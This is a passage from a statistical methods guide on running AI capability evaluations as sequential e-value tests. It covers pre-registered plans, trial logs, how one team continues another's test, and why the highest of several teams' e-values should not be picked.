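| Claim | Threshold, tasks, compute limits and scoring rule | Nothing |
| Methods | Starting list and rule for adding methods | Which method runs next, and new versions before their first trial |
| Evidence | Starting shares and rule for combining methods | Stakes, before each trial |
| Errors | Limits on false alarms and false clearances | When to stop |
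| Faults | How to score crashes, refusals and shortcuts | Nothing |

The evaluator should store this plan somewhere that records the date and keeps old versions, so others can see whether it changed. Tuning runs on development tasks belong in a separate record.

The log should record each trial's place in the starting order, the model version, the elicitation method and its version, the task, the random seed and the compute limit. It should also include the stake and the reason for choosing that method, time-stamped before the run began. After the run, the evaluator adds the grader's score, any human correction and the new wealth. Someone else can then recompute the e-value from the log and confirm that every stake was set before its result.

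The log should also include crashed and abandoned runs and each decision to stop or continue. Optstop records its stopping decisions and the reasons for them. AISI points out that this lets others check a claimed saving. If transcripts contain dangerous details, the evaluator can publish the scores and stakes and show the transcripts only to trusted reviewers.

### Continuing another team's test

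If one team runs out of time, a second can multiply the reported e-value by the wealth from its own bets, just as a single evaluator can carry wealth over to a new method. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that products of e-values remain valid when the data determine the stopping time, whereas products of p-values do not. The second team can therefore base its decision to continue on how promising the first result looked.

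The two teams must test the same claim, with the same threshold, tasks, compute limits and scoring rule, and the claim's list of methods must cover both teams' work. If the developer has updated the model, the second team can continue only if the original null covered later versions. The second team's bets must be fair given everything it has learned from the first team's log. Drawing a fresh random task for each trial normally keeps the bets fair, as long as the model can't access files from earlier runs.

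The second team carries forward the wealth the first team had when it stopped, even if that wealth is disappointing or was higher earlier. The second team could instead start a separate test with a wealth of 1, but the two tests together would then have up to a 10% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

Choosing among several teams' results causes a similar problem. If ten teams test the same model and a later team continues from the highest of their e-values, the expected value of that starting point under the null could be as high as 10, when it should be at most 1. The later team can validly start from the average of all ten e-values, as long as nobody leaves out the low ones. Registering evaluations publicly when they begin would make missing results easier to notice.

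For a claim of absence, the first team should report each method's reversed wealth separately. Suppose plain prompting's wealth has already reached 20, the scaffold has failed on all 89 of its runs, and fine-tuning has not started. At the highest stake, the scaffold's wealth is about 6, so it needs 60 more straight failures to reach 20, while fine-tuning needs the full 149. The second team can therefore finish with 209 runs. If the first team had reported only the smallest wealth, which is 1, the second team would have had to start again and do 447.
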